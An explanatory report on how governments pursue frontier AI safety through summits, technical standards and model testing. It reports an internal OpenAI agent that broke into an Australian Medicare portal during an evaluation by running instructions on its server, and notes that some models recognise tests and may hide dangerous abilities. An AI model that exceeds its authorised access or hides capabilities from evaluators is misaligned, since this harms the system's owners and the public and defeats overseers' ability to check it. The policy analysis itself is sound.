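# Summits, standards and testing: how governments pursue the safety of frontier AI

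## What governments are trying to control, and the three strategies

Frontier AI safety policy deals with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. It became a field of its own in November 2023, when the British government brought other governments and the leading AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Governments have since relied on three main strategies. They convene states and companies to agree on risks and make promises, they write technical standards, and they test models, either by agreement with the developer or under legal powers.

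### What frontier AI is and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing prose, fixing software and answering questions about chemistry, whereas an older system might only have recognised number plates. An agent is a general-purpose model given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

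The words "of their time" are hard to write into law because the boundary keeps moving. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold of computing power. That definition follows what people worry about, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. US state bills often go by the amount of computation used in training, as shown in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. A developer can calculate that amount in advance, but it is a poorer guide to capability than it used to be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that the governments at Bletchley commissioned, points out that developers now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which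 a training threshold does not capture.

Few organisations build such models, and nearly all of them are companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Industry produced 91.6% of the year's total. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, and "notable" is a broader label than "frontier", so even fewer developers build frontier models, and most governments that worry about frontier AI have no such developer in their own country. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

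### What developers know and governments don't

A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during training, and how the model scored on internal tests. It publishes little of this, sometimes for good reasons such as security or trade secrets. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. An outside laboratory cannot easily check the work by repeating it, because developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

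The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). A legal power to request information helps only a little, because the regulator must already know whom to ask. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

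Developers, however, cannot always predict what a new model will do, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden during the test. Forcing a company to disclose everything it knows would therefore close the information gap between company and state, but only better science can close the evaluation gap. In the meantime, officials have to decide whether to act early, which may lock in a useless rule, or wait, which may leave the public exposed.

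### The risks, and a breach in Australia

Three dangers dominate the debate. In a cyber attack, a model finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them, either for a criminal or hostile state or while pursuing its own task. In biological misuse, a model gives someone without training the expert help needed to make a dangerous pathogen. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

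The evidence for these risks is uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyber operations. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of control was still a possible future risk, as the same report found that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

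Four months later, in the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government server while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a public tip-off inbox at the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there opened the message a day and a half later,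 and the prime minister's office heard of the breach on 19 September.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the incident was possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that Australia had conveyed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. The silence about the breach made it a government concern as much as the breach itself did. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the breach might never have come to light without the company's own email.

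Nobody had told the agent to break in, but nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop it, so the case is not loss of control in the full sense. The breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating the unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A government check scheduled just before release could have come too late.

### Agreement, method and evidence

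The strategies are easiest to tell apart by what they produce. Summits produce agreements, standards committees produce shared methods, and state testing bodies produce evidence about particular models. Suppose governments fear a model's ability to break into computer networks. At a summit, they can get developers to promise to test for this ability and hold back a model that has too much of it. A standards committee can decide which networks the test uses, how many attempts the model gets, how much help it receives, and what score counts as dangerous. A state testing body can then test one model and report that it got into seven networks out of ten.

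The series of summits that began at Bletchley has led to declarations by states and to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at Seoul in May 2024. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) classes all of these as voluntary outcomes. The summits also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, but its evidence covers the whole field, so a minister cannot use it to judge whether a particular new model is safe.

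A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out how to do or measure something. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no established common standards for advanced AI safety. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Until standards exist, the EU is using a code of practice, drawn up with industry and experts, to show providers how they can meet those duties.

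An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. The two best-known state testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American centre now called CAISSI, which was originally the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give both bodies early access to their models.

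| | Convening | Writing standards | Testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | A declaration by states, or a set of promises by companies | A document that sets out how to do or measure something | A finding about one model |
| Who takes part | Heads of government, ministers, company executives, invited researchers | Experts from companies, standards bodies, research and civil society, sometimes at a government's request | A state testing body and one developer, or an auditor whom the law requires |
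| Legal force | Usually none; a treaty would bind the states that ratify it | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the document | None where access rests on agreement; binding where a statute lets officials demand a test |
| Speed | Months from invitation to text | Often years; a code of practice can be quicker | Quick for each model, once staff and access are in place |
| Cost, in relative terms | Low in money, high in ministers' attention | Moderate, mostly experts' time over many meetings | High and recurring: specialist staff, computing power, secure facilities |

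The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation, Bengio and colleagues observe, typically takes years. Test results go out of date faster than anything the other strategies produce, because each result covers one version of one model with one set of safeguards, so testing is a less complete answer to this mismatch than it first appears. A sound testing method, however, remains useful after the model it was first tried on has been replaced.

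Governments can also leave courts to award damages, or they can restrict who may use a model. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Such measures matter to the three strategies mainly as a background threat.

### Voluntary and binding

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A binding rule carries such a penalty, for instance a fine or an order to withdraw a product. Summits, standards and testing can each be voluntary or binding. States can leave a summit with a declaration or negotiate a treaty. Engineers can ignore a standard until a statute or a customer's contract requires it. A testing body may depend on a company's invitation or have a legal right of access to models. *Britain's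 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

Voluntary commitments can become law. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. CSIS compared those commitments with the EU's code, six US state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication. Publishing a safety framework is now a legal duty in California and New York.

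Requirements for outside testing have been harder to pass. New York's bill at first required third-party evaluation, but the clause was removed before the bill was signed. California's bill gained a similar clause in July 2025 but later lost it, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept its requirement. These laws are all binding, but they differ considerably in how much they require of companies.

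Some instruments fall between voluntary and binding. Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. But a company that follows one is legally presumed to have met the duties that standard covers, while a company that doesn't must prove compliance another way. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standards.

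### Three tests of effectiveness

A strategy can work in at least three senses. The least demanding is that it produced its intended output, such as a summit text, a finished standard or a completed evaluation of a model. This is easy to check, and much of the published measurement stops here. For example, the World Internet Conference rated the readiness of 24 countries from public information on their laws, institutions and procedures, so its ratings describe what governments have set up. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on evaluation, verification and accountability.

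The next test is whether companies changed their conduct. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but we can't credit the promises made at Seoul without knowing what the companies would have done anyway. The same problem applies to binding rules. CSIS finds that the US state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. Such a law may change very little when it takes effect, but it may still be useful because it stops companies from backsliding and holds laggards to the same practice.

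The most important test is whether risk fell, which is also the hardest test to pass or even to apply. The worst outcomes are rare, so their absence is weak evidence that a policy worked. Suppose a measure halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Three years without a catastrophe would be 97% likely with the measure and 94% likely without it. And if models grow more capable each month, total risk may rise even while a good policy keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been.

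Counting smaller incidents doesn't fully solve this problem, because the count depends on how hard somebody looks. Information Age reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents, after a review that costs it over $500,000 a day. The number of known incidents rose because the company searched its records. Until September, no government's statistics would have included the Medicare breach. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting law, which would probably increase the number of recorded incidents in its first year even if it made the country safer.

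In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal duties in Europe, South Korea and California would affect company practice or harm. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work. Attackers cannot use a flaw that a developer repairs before release, but how much danger the repair removes depends on whether anyone would have found that flaw and on how many others remain.

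## The case for convening governments and companies at summits

The first argument for summits is that AI risks cross borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare server, Australia had no say in how the company had built or tested it. Governments at the first summit agreed in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and so best addressed through cooperation. Six months later in Seoul, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said that ensuring AI safety was beyond "a single country or company alone", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024).

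Summits can complement national policy. In November 2026, shortly before a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Goldberg interviewed Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill called national action indispensable and argued that cooperation can make national approaches stronger and more compatible without forcing one model on everybody. He said it also helps countries that cannot assess the risks themselves. By his count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier.

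The next step in the argument is that governments need a shared understanding of the risks before they can agree on rules. If one government believes that a model can help a novice make a pathogen and another believes it can't, they won't agree on how to prevent it. Under the Bletchley agenda, governments would first identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them, then write their own policies, which could differ by country. The weakness of this sequence is that the first stage has no natural end, since there is always more to understand about a technology that changes so quickly. The Bletchley Declaration set no deadline for moving on to rules.

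Supporters also value summits because they set deadlines. Officials can negotiate for months without result because they cannot commit much money or political capital themselves. A prime minister who has invited the world's press needs something to announce, and an executive who has agreed to attend doesn't want to come with nothing to offer. Before Bletchley, British officials pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The government also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute and commission an international scientific report. It is harder to say what would have happened without the summit. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, so in that case the deadline probably sped up an existing plan.

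Some supporters hope the summits will lead to more permanent institutions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a path to an international AI agency modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites. National testing bodies would run the first evaluations and form a network. Governments would use the summits to agree on safeguards, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build and assumed a summit every six to twelve months. The gaps have since grown, from about six months before Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva.

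### How a summit comes together

The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host largely runs its own summit. Countries volunteer to host, and Switzerland's bid took almost eight months. It began in June 2025 with the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, told two departments to start preparing with India, host of the preceding summit. In January 2026 it confirmed in its *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had secured the funding, and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin announced there in February that Switzerland would host. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

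The host also chooses the guests, and this decides much of what a summit can achieve. Britain invited China to Bletchley, which made the declaration far more significant than a statement by allies would have been. On the second day, Britain held a smaller meeting about safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China is not on the list. A large, mixed group can agree on principles, but governments are less willing to discuss access to models in front of their rivals.

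Officials settle most of the declaration before the leaders arrive. The UK Government (2023) announced the Bletchley agreement on the summit's first day, while talks continued. Leaders therefore contribute authority and a deadline more than they shape the wording. Because every government has to accept every sentence, the text tends to be limited to what the most reluctant one is comfortable with. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including once in its central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

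Companies make promises separate from the states' declaration, which they don't sign. Officials work out these promises with them beforehand. A host may also commission work due at a later summit, which gives the series some continuity even though the organisers change each time.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 had a narrow agenda. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that its purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. In their declaration, the governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Every country that attended agreed to the text, which lists 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia.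 New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Britain's testing institute, the scientific report and the series of summits all came out of Bletchley and lasted. The declaration gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but it required nothing. Its main value was that the United States and China had accepted the same description of the problem. Such agreement was far from certain in 2023, because many experts and officials still thought talk of catastrophic risk was a distraction.

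Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, the same governments that had attended the smaller meeting at Bletchley. In an annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they agreed to coordinate their scientific work on safety, which prepared the way for the International Network of testing bodies.

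The ministers' text went furthest. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations would develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. A threshold is the point at which a model's capabilities, such as helping a user build a chemical or biological weapon, would pose a severe risk without mitigation. The governments were to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. China did not sign the text. The ministers also stressed innovation and inclusivity, which had been minor themes at Bletchley and soon became the main ones.

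### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most specific text the summit series has produced. The first sixteen companies to make them included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as China's Zhipu AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and France's Mistral. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the total had reached 20 organisations by February 2025.

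Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks in time for the summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a research database of AI policy documents, notes that the text is built around three outcomes. Good risk management is the first outcome and covers points 1 to 5 below. Accountability covers point 6, and transparency covers points 7 and 8. In shortened form, the companies promised to:

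1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking internal and outside evaluations into account.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close a model comes to them.
3. Explain how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy it at all if no measure can keep the risk below that level.
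5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
6. Give people inside the company clear responsibility for these promises and enough resources to keep them.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and share further detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.
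8. Explain how, if at all, governments, researchers and the public take part in assessing the risks.

Point 4 is remarkable because companies competing for the same customers publicly accepted that there are models they should not build. But it depends entirely on point 2, under which each company sets its own thresholds. Companies are supposed to take input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, but no outsider has to approve the result, so a company can set a threshold so high that it never has to stop. The next day, ministers promised shared thresholds that could have prevented this, but the Paris summit ended without them.

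Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that the commitments set a precedent for global standards on AI safety, but others wanted legislation. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and cited a report that three of four developers had yet to give the institute the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first. This didn't answer the question, but no government had previously persuaded so many developers, from so many countries, to accept one text, though that doesn't show whether they have kept to it.

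### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Safety was now one of several themes, alongside jobs, energy use, public-interest AI and market concentration. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement mentioned the Bletchley and Seoul summits but added no obligations on frontier risks.

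The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for different reasons. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that he had come to talk about opportunity. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The summit's lasting results were mostly money and institutions outside frontier safety, such as Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that started with $400 million. The summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul.

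India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the broadest so far. According to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China. The declaration's seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras, include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Only the pillar on secure and trusted AI is close to Bletchley's subject. The text calls for more international cooperation while respecting national sovereignty, which leaves every signatory free to act as it chooses.

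Developers also promised at New Delhi to share aggregated data about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both commitments are useful, particularly to countries whose languages the usual tests don't cover, but neither limits what a company may build. Bernard Maissen, the Swiss official responsible for communications policy, called the summit "extremely significant" in NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*, though as a representative of the next host he had reasons to be polite. Any lasting effect of the summit on frontier safety is hard to find so far.

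### Why "safety" became "action" and then "impact"

The changing names reflect the hosts' interests. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, and they worry at least as much about being left without computing power, skilled people and models that work in their languages. A meeting devoted to what a few American and Chinese companies might do wrong offers them little. France wanted investment in European AI, and India wanted to speak for developing countries. Parmelin later praised it for "amplifying underrepresented voices", especially those from the Global South.

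The Biden administration had helped to build the safety agenda, but by the time of the Paris summit Donald Trump had returned to office. This gave any host who wanted an American signature another good reason to avoid anything that looked like a step towards regulation. That probably helps to explain why the United States could accept the New Delhi declaration a year after it had rejected the Paris statement.

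There is also a safety argument for the broader agenda. Gill told Goldberg that risks from frontier models matter, but that harm can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context. A hospital can hurt patients with a mediocre model, for example. Gill is right about this, but it doesn't follow that one summit should cover everything. Ministers have two days and can press for only a few things, and they can easily leave extreme risks from frontier models for the next meeting because those risks have not yet caused a disaster.

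The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of a summit's importance. It grew from 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley to 88 countries and organisations at New Delhi, while the commitments on frontier AI became weaker. Seoul had the smallest group of leaders but produced the strongest text, which came from companies rather than governments.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report has stayed closest to the original purpose. At Bletchley the governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. According to the ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it was to gather the latest research worldwide and build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025,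 shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers control the content. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, governments that disagree about regulation can more easily use the same evidence. This also makes the report more like the climate panel's scientific assessments than a campaign document.

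The 2026 edition focuses more narrowly than its predecessor on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it brings, and how well the available methods manage them. Its findings, such as those on cyber misuse and loss of control, are often uncomfortable for both sides of the debate. Bengio and colleagues also described abilities as uneven, with systems that solve very hard mathematical problems but still fail at some simple tasks. A minister who has read the report can't credibly say that the risks are imaginary or that science has settled how large they are.

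The report's greatest weakness is that it takes a year to write, so it describes models that developers have already replaced. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 for this reason, but the 2026 edition still came too early to cover the Medicare breach. The report can still correct false beliefs and direct researchers towards open questions, which go out of date more slowly.

### The plan for Geneva

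The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. NDTV (2026) reported in July that the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency.

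In August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. She is a physicist who led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the preparations, helps shape the summit's scientific and political focus, and is supposed to recruit prominent participants and suggest possible results. The main event will cost around CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reported that, to save money, Switzerland plans to ask private companies to contribute and will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government. It is inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead.

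This choice gives up some of what makes a summit useful. Ministers can sign a declaration, but they usually cannot overrule a finance ministry or a security service. In October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house, called for the Geneva summit to focus on global AI risks and for more resources to reach results that others could verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026) reported that politicians from across the spectrum also wanted heads of state and the chief executives of the big technology companies to attend.

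In November the Federal Council rejected a motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, who wanted Geneva to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe risks from especially powerful AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government partly shared the motion's concern. Less than a week later, the government agreed to accept the cross-party motions, which would have it work at Geneva towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models and support an international network that ensures independent evaluation and verification. cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* notes that the government gave no reasons, and that the National Council will vote next. The two decisions suggest that Switzerland is willing to seek common standards but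 does not want to begin treaty negotiations.

Preparatory events have begun under the name "Road to Geneva". Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* describes a meeting in Bengaluru on 1 December, where Indian and Swiss officials and researchers discussed public AI infrastructure, including access to computing power, secure data sharing and energy-efficient data centres. That agenda is closer to the New Delhi summit's than to Bletchley's. In ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), Swiss contributors had earlier asked for open infrastructure that outsiders can audit and for practical tools that remain useful after the summit.

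### Have the summits become trade fairs?

Critics of the series complain that it has turned into a trade fair, where governments advertise for investment and companies advertise their products. Some of what the hosts have done supports this complaint. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, and India ran a large exhibition alongside its summit. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, said in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) that his most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. The industry association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, is planning a major side event, according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

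The organisers reply that innovation and trust support each other. Rösti assigns the innovation half of the programme mainly to business and research, and the trust half to governments, because many open questions about regulation need answers from more than one country. The Swiss Federal Council has also promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

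That promise addresses the suspicion that companies might pay to shape the agenda, but not the problem of a host that wants to attract those companies for its own reasons. Rösti has said that regulation should be minimal to avoid hindering innovation. Still, a summit can cover both commerce and safety. Innovation was on the programme at Seoul, where companies made their most demanding promises, and executives may be more willing to attend a summit that also offers them business.

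A better test is whether anybody at the summit has the job of producing a text on extreme risks, as British and Korean officials did at Seoul. At Geneva, such a text might lead to what Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and a leading supporter of the cross-party motions, proposes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the greatest risks from critical AI systems in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel, and Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute to become an independent laboratory for AI. He also wrote that the government had become interested in the subject after some hesitation. But the motions he supports bind the government only if both chambers of parliament pass them, and the summit is little more than six months away.

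## The case for writing technical standards

The companies that promised at Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models could still choose how. One developer might ask its model twenty questions about nerve agents and record that it refused. Another might pay chemists to work with its model for a month. Both could truthfully say that they had assessed the risk. A duty to "assess serious risks" means little until someone specifies how to carry it out. Supporters of technical standards want experts to do that once, for everyone.

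A common method also lets people in many countries check the same thing. A hospital buying an AI system can ask whether the supplier followed the standard instead of designing its own test. An auditor can compare the supplier's files with a list of requirements. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless can ask whether it did what others in its field consider normal. The developer can prepare one set of evidence for several governments.

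According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), standards can also give evaluations a common baseline. Without one, a minister who hears that two models scored 40% and 60% on "dangerous cyber capability" can't tell which is more dangerous, because the developers may have used different tasks, tools and numbers of attempts.

Technical standards can sometimes spread among countries that can't agree on a treaty. Governments that disagree about whether to regulate frontier AI may still agree on how to measure it, and their experts already sit on the same committees. Under world trade rules, countries are generally expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A good testing standard could therefore become part of the law in countries that have no AI testers of their own.

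A committee can only standardise a method that works, so the case for standards also depends on whether the science is ready. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed shared testing practices and incident response plans among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards. It listed techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings among those that needed more basic research. The division is sensible, but testing is less settled than the list implies, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

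Critics also worry about who writes the standards. Developers employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, so a committee without them would write a worse standard, but one they dominate may prefer tests that their models already pass. According to a presentation on the website of the Council of the EU, the European committee on AI has set up a task group to include a wider range of participants. That helps, but consumer groups may still lack the money to send an expert to years of meetings.

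### How a committee makes a standard

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, run a joint subcommittee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. They are private bodies, but their members are national delegations with equal votes. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. Both committees take a document through roughly the same stages:

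1. Proposal. A national standards body usually proposes a topic, and the members of SC 42 vote on whether to take it up. JTC 21 can start in the same way, but its work for the AI Act answers a formal request from the European Commission.
2. Drafting. A working group of experts, mostly nominees of the national bodies, writes a draft and revises it over many meetings.
3. Comment. The draft goes out to all national members, who consult companies, researchers and others at home and send back comments. In Europe this stage is the "enquiry".
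4. Vote. An ISO draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. In CEN and CENELEC, the votes of larger countries count for more.
5. Publication. ISO and IEC sell the finished document, and countries may adopt or ignore it. European members have to adopt a European standard as their own national standard and withdraw any that conflicts with it.

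The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. Shortly before the enquiry on this standard began, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) said that drafts with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. The committee would then address the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure. Skipping the vote saves time, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

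EN 18286 seems to have gone through a vote anyway. Its catalogue entry in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a vote that closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. A draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official website on standards and quality, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published documents include several technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so their number is a poor measure of how much of the AI Act they cover.

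SC 42 works on what its members propose, so it cannot decide by itself that a new frontier risk needs a standard. It typically revises standards every five years, although it may start earlier. Most of its standards are also behind a paywall, so a charity may have to buy one before it can check a developer's claim.

### Managing a company and testing a model

Much of the recent work on AI standards describes how to run an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. EN 18286 is also a management standard, but JTC 21 wrote it around Article 17 of the AI Act, which sets requirements for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law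 enforcement.

A standard for testing or measuring a model describes how to obtain a result, from choosing tasks to reporting uncertainty. An inspection of a ladder factory's records can show that the factory is well run, and so more likely to make strong ladders, but finding out how much weight a ladder holds requires testing it. Similarly, a developer could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI and still release a model that can plan a cyber attack.

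Management standards came first for good reasons. They draw on decades of experience in other industries, and they remain valid when a new model appears. A test can become useless within months because every model passes it, and a developer can spoil a published test by letting the questions into its training data. A testing standard for frontier AI would probably have to specify a fixed method and keep the questions secret and replaceable.

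SC 42 has published work on assessing the robustness of neural networks, or how well they cope with unusual or altered inputs. But *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that standards bodies had mostly worked on AI in general, and that testing and measurement needed more attention.

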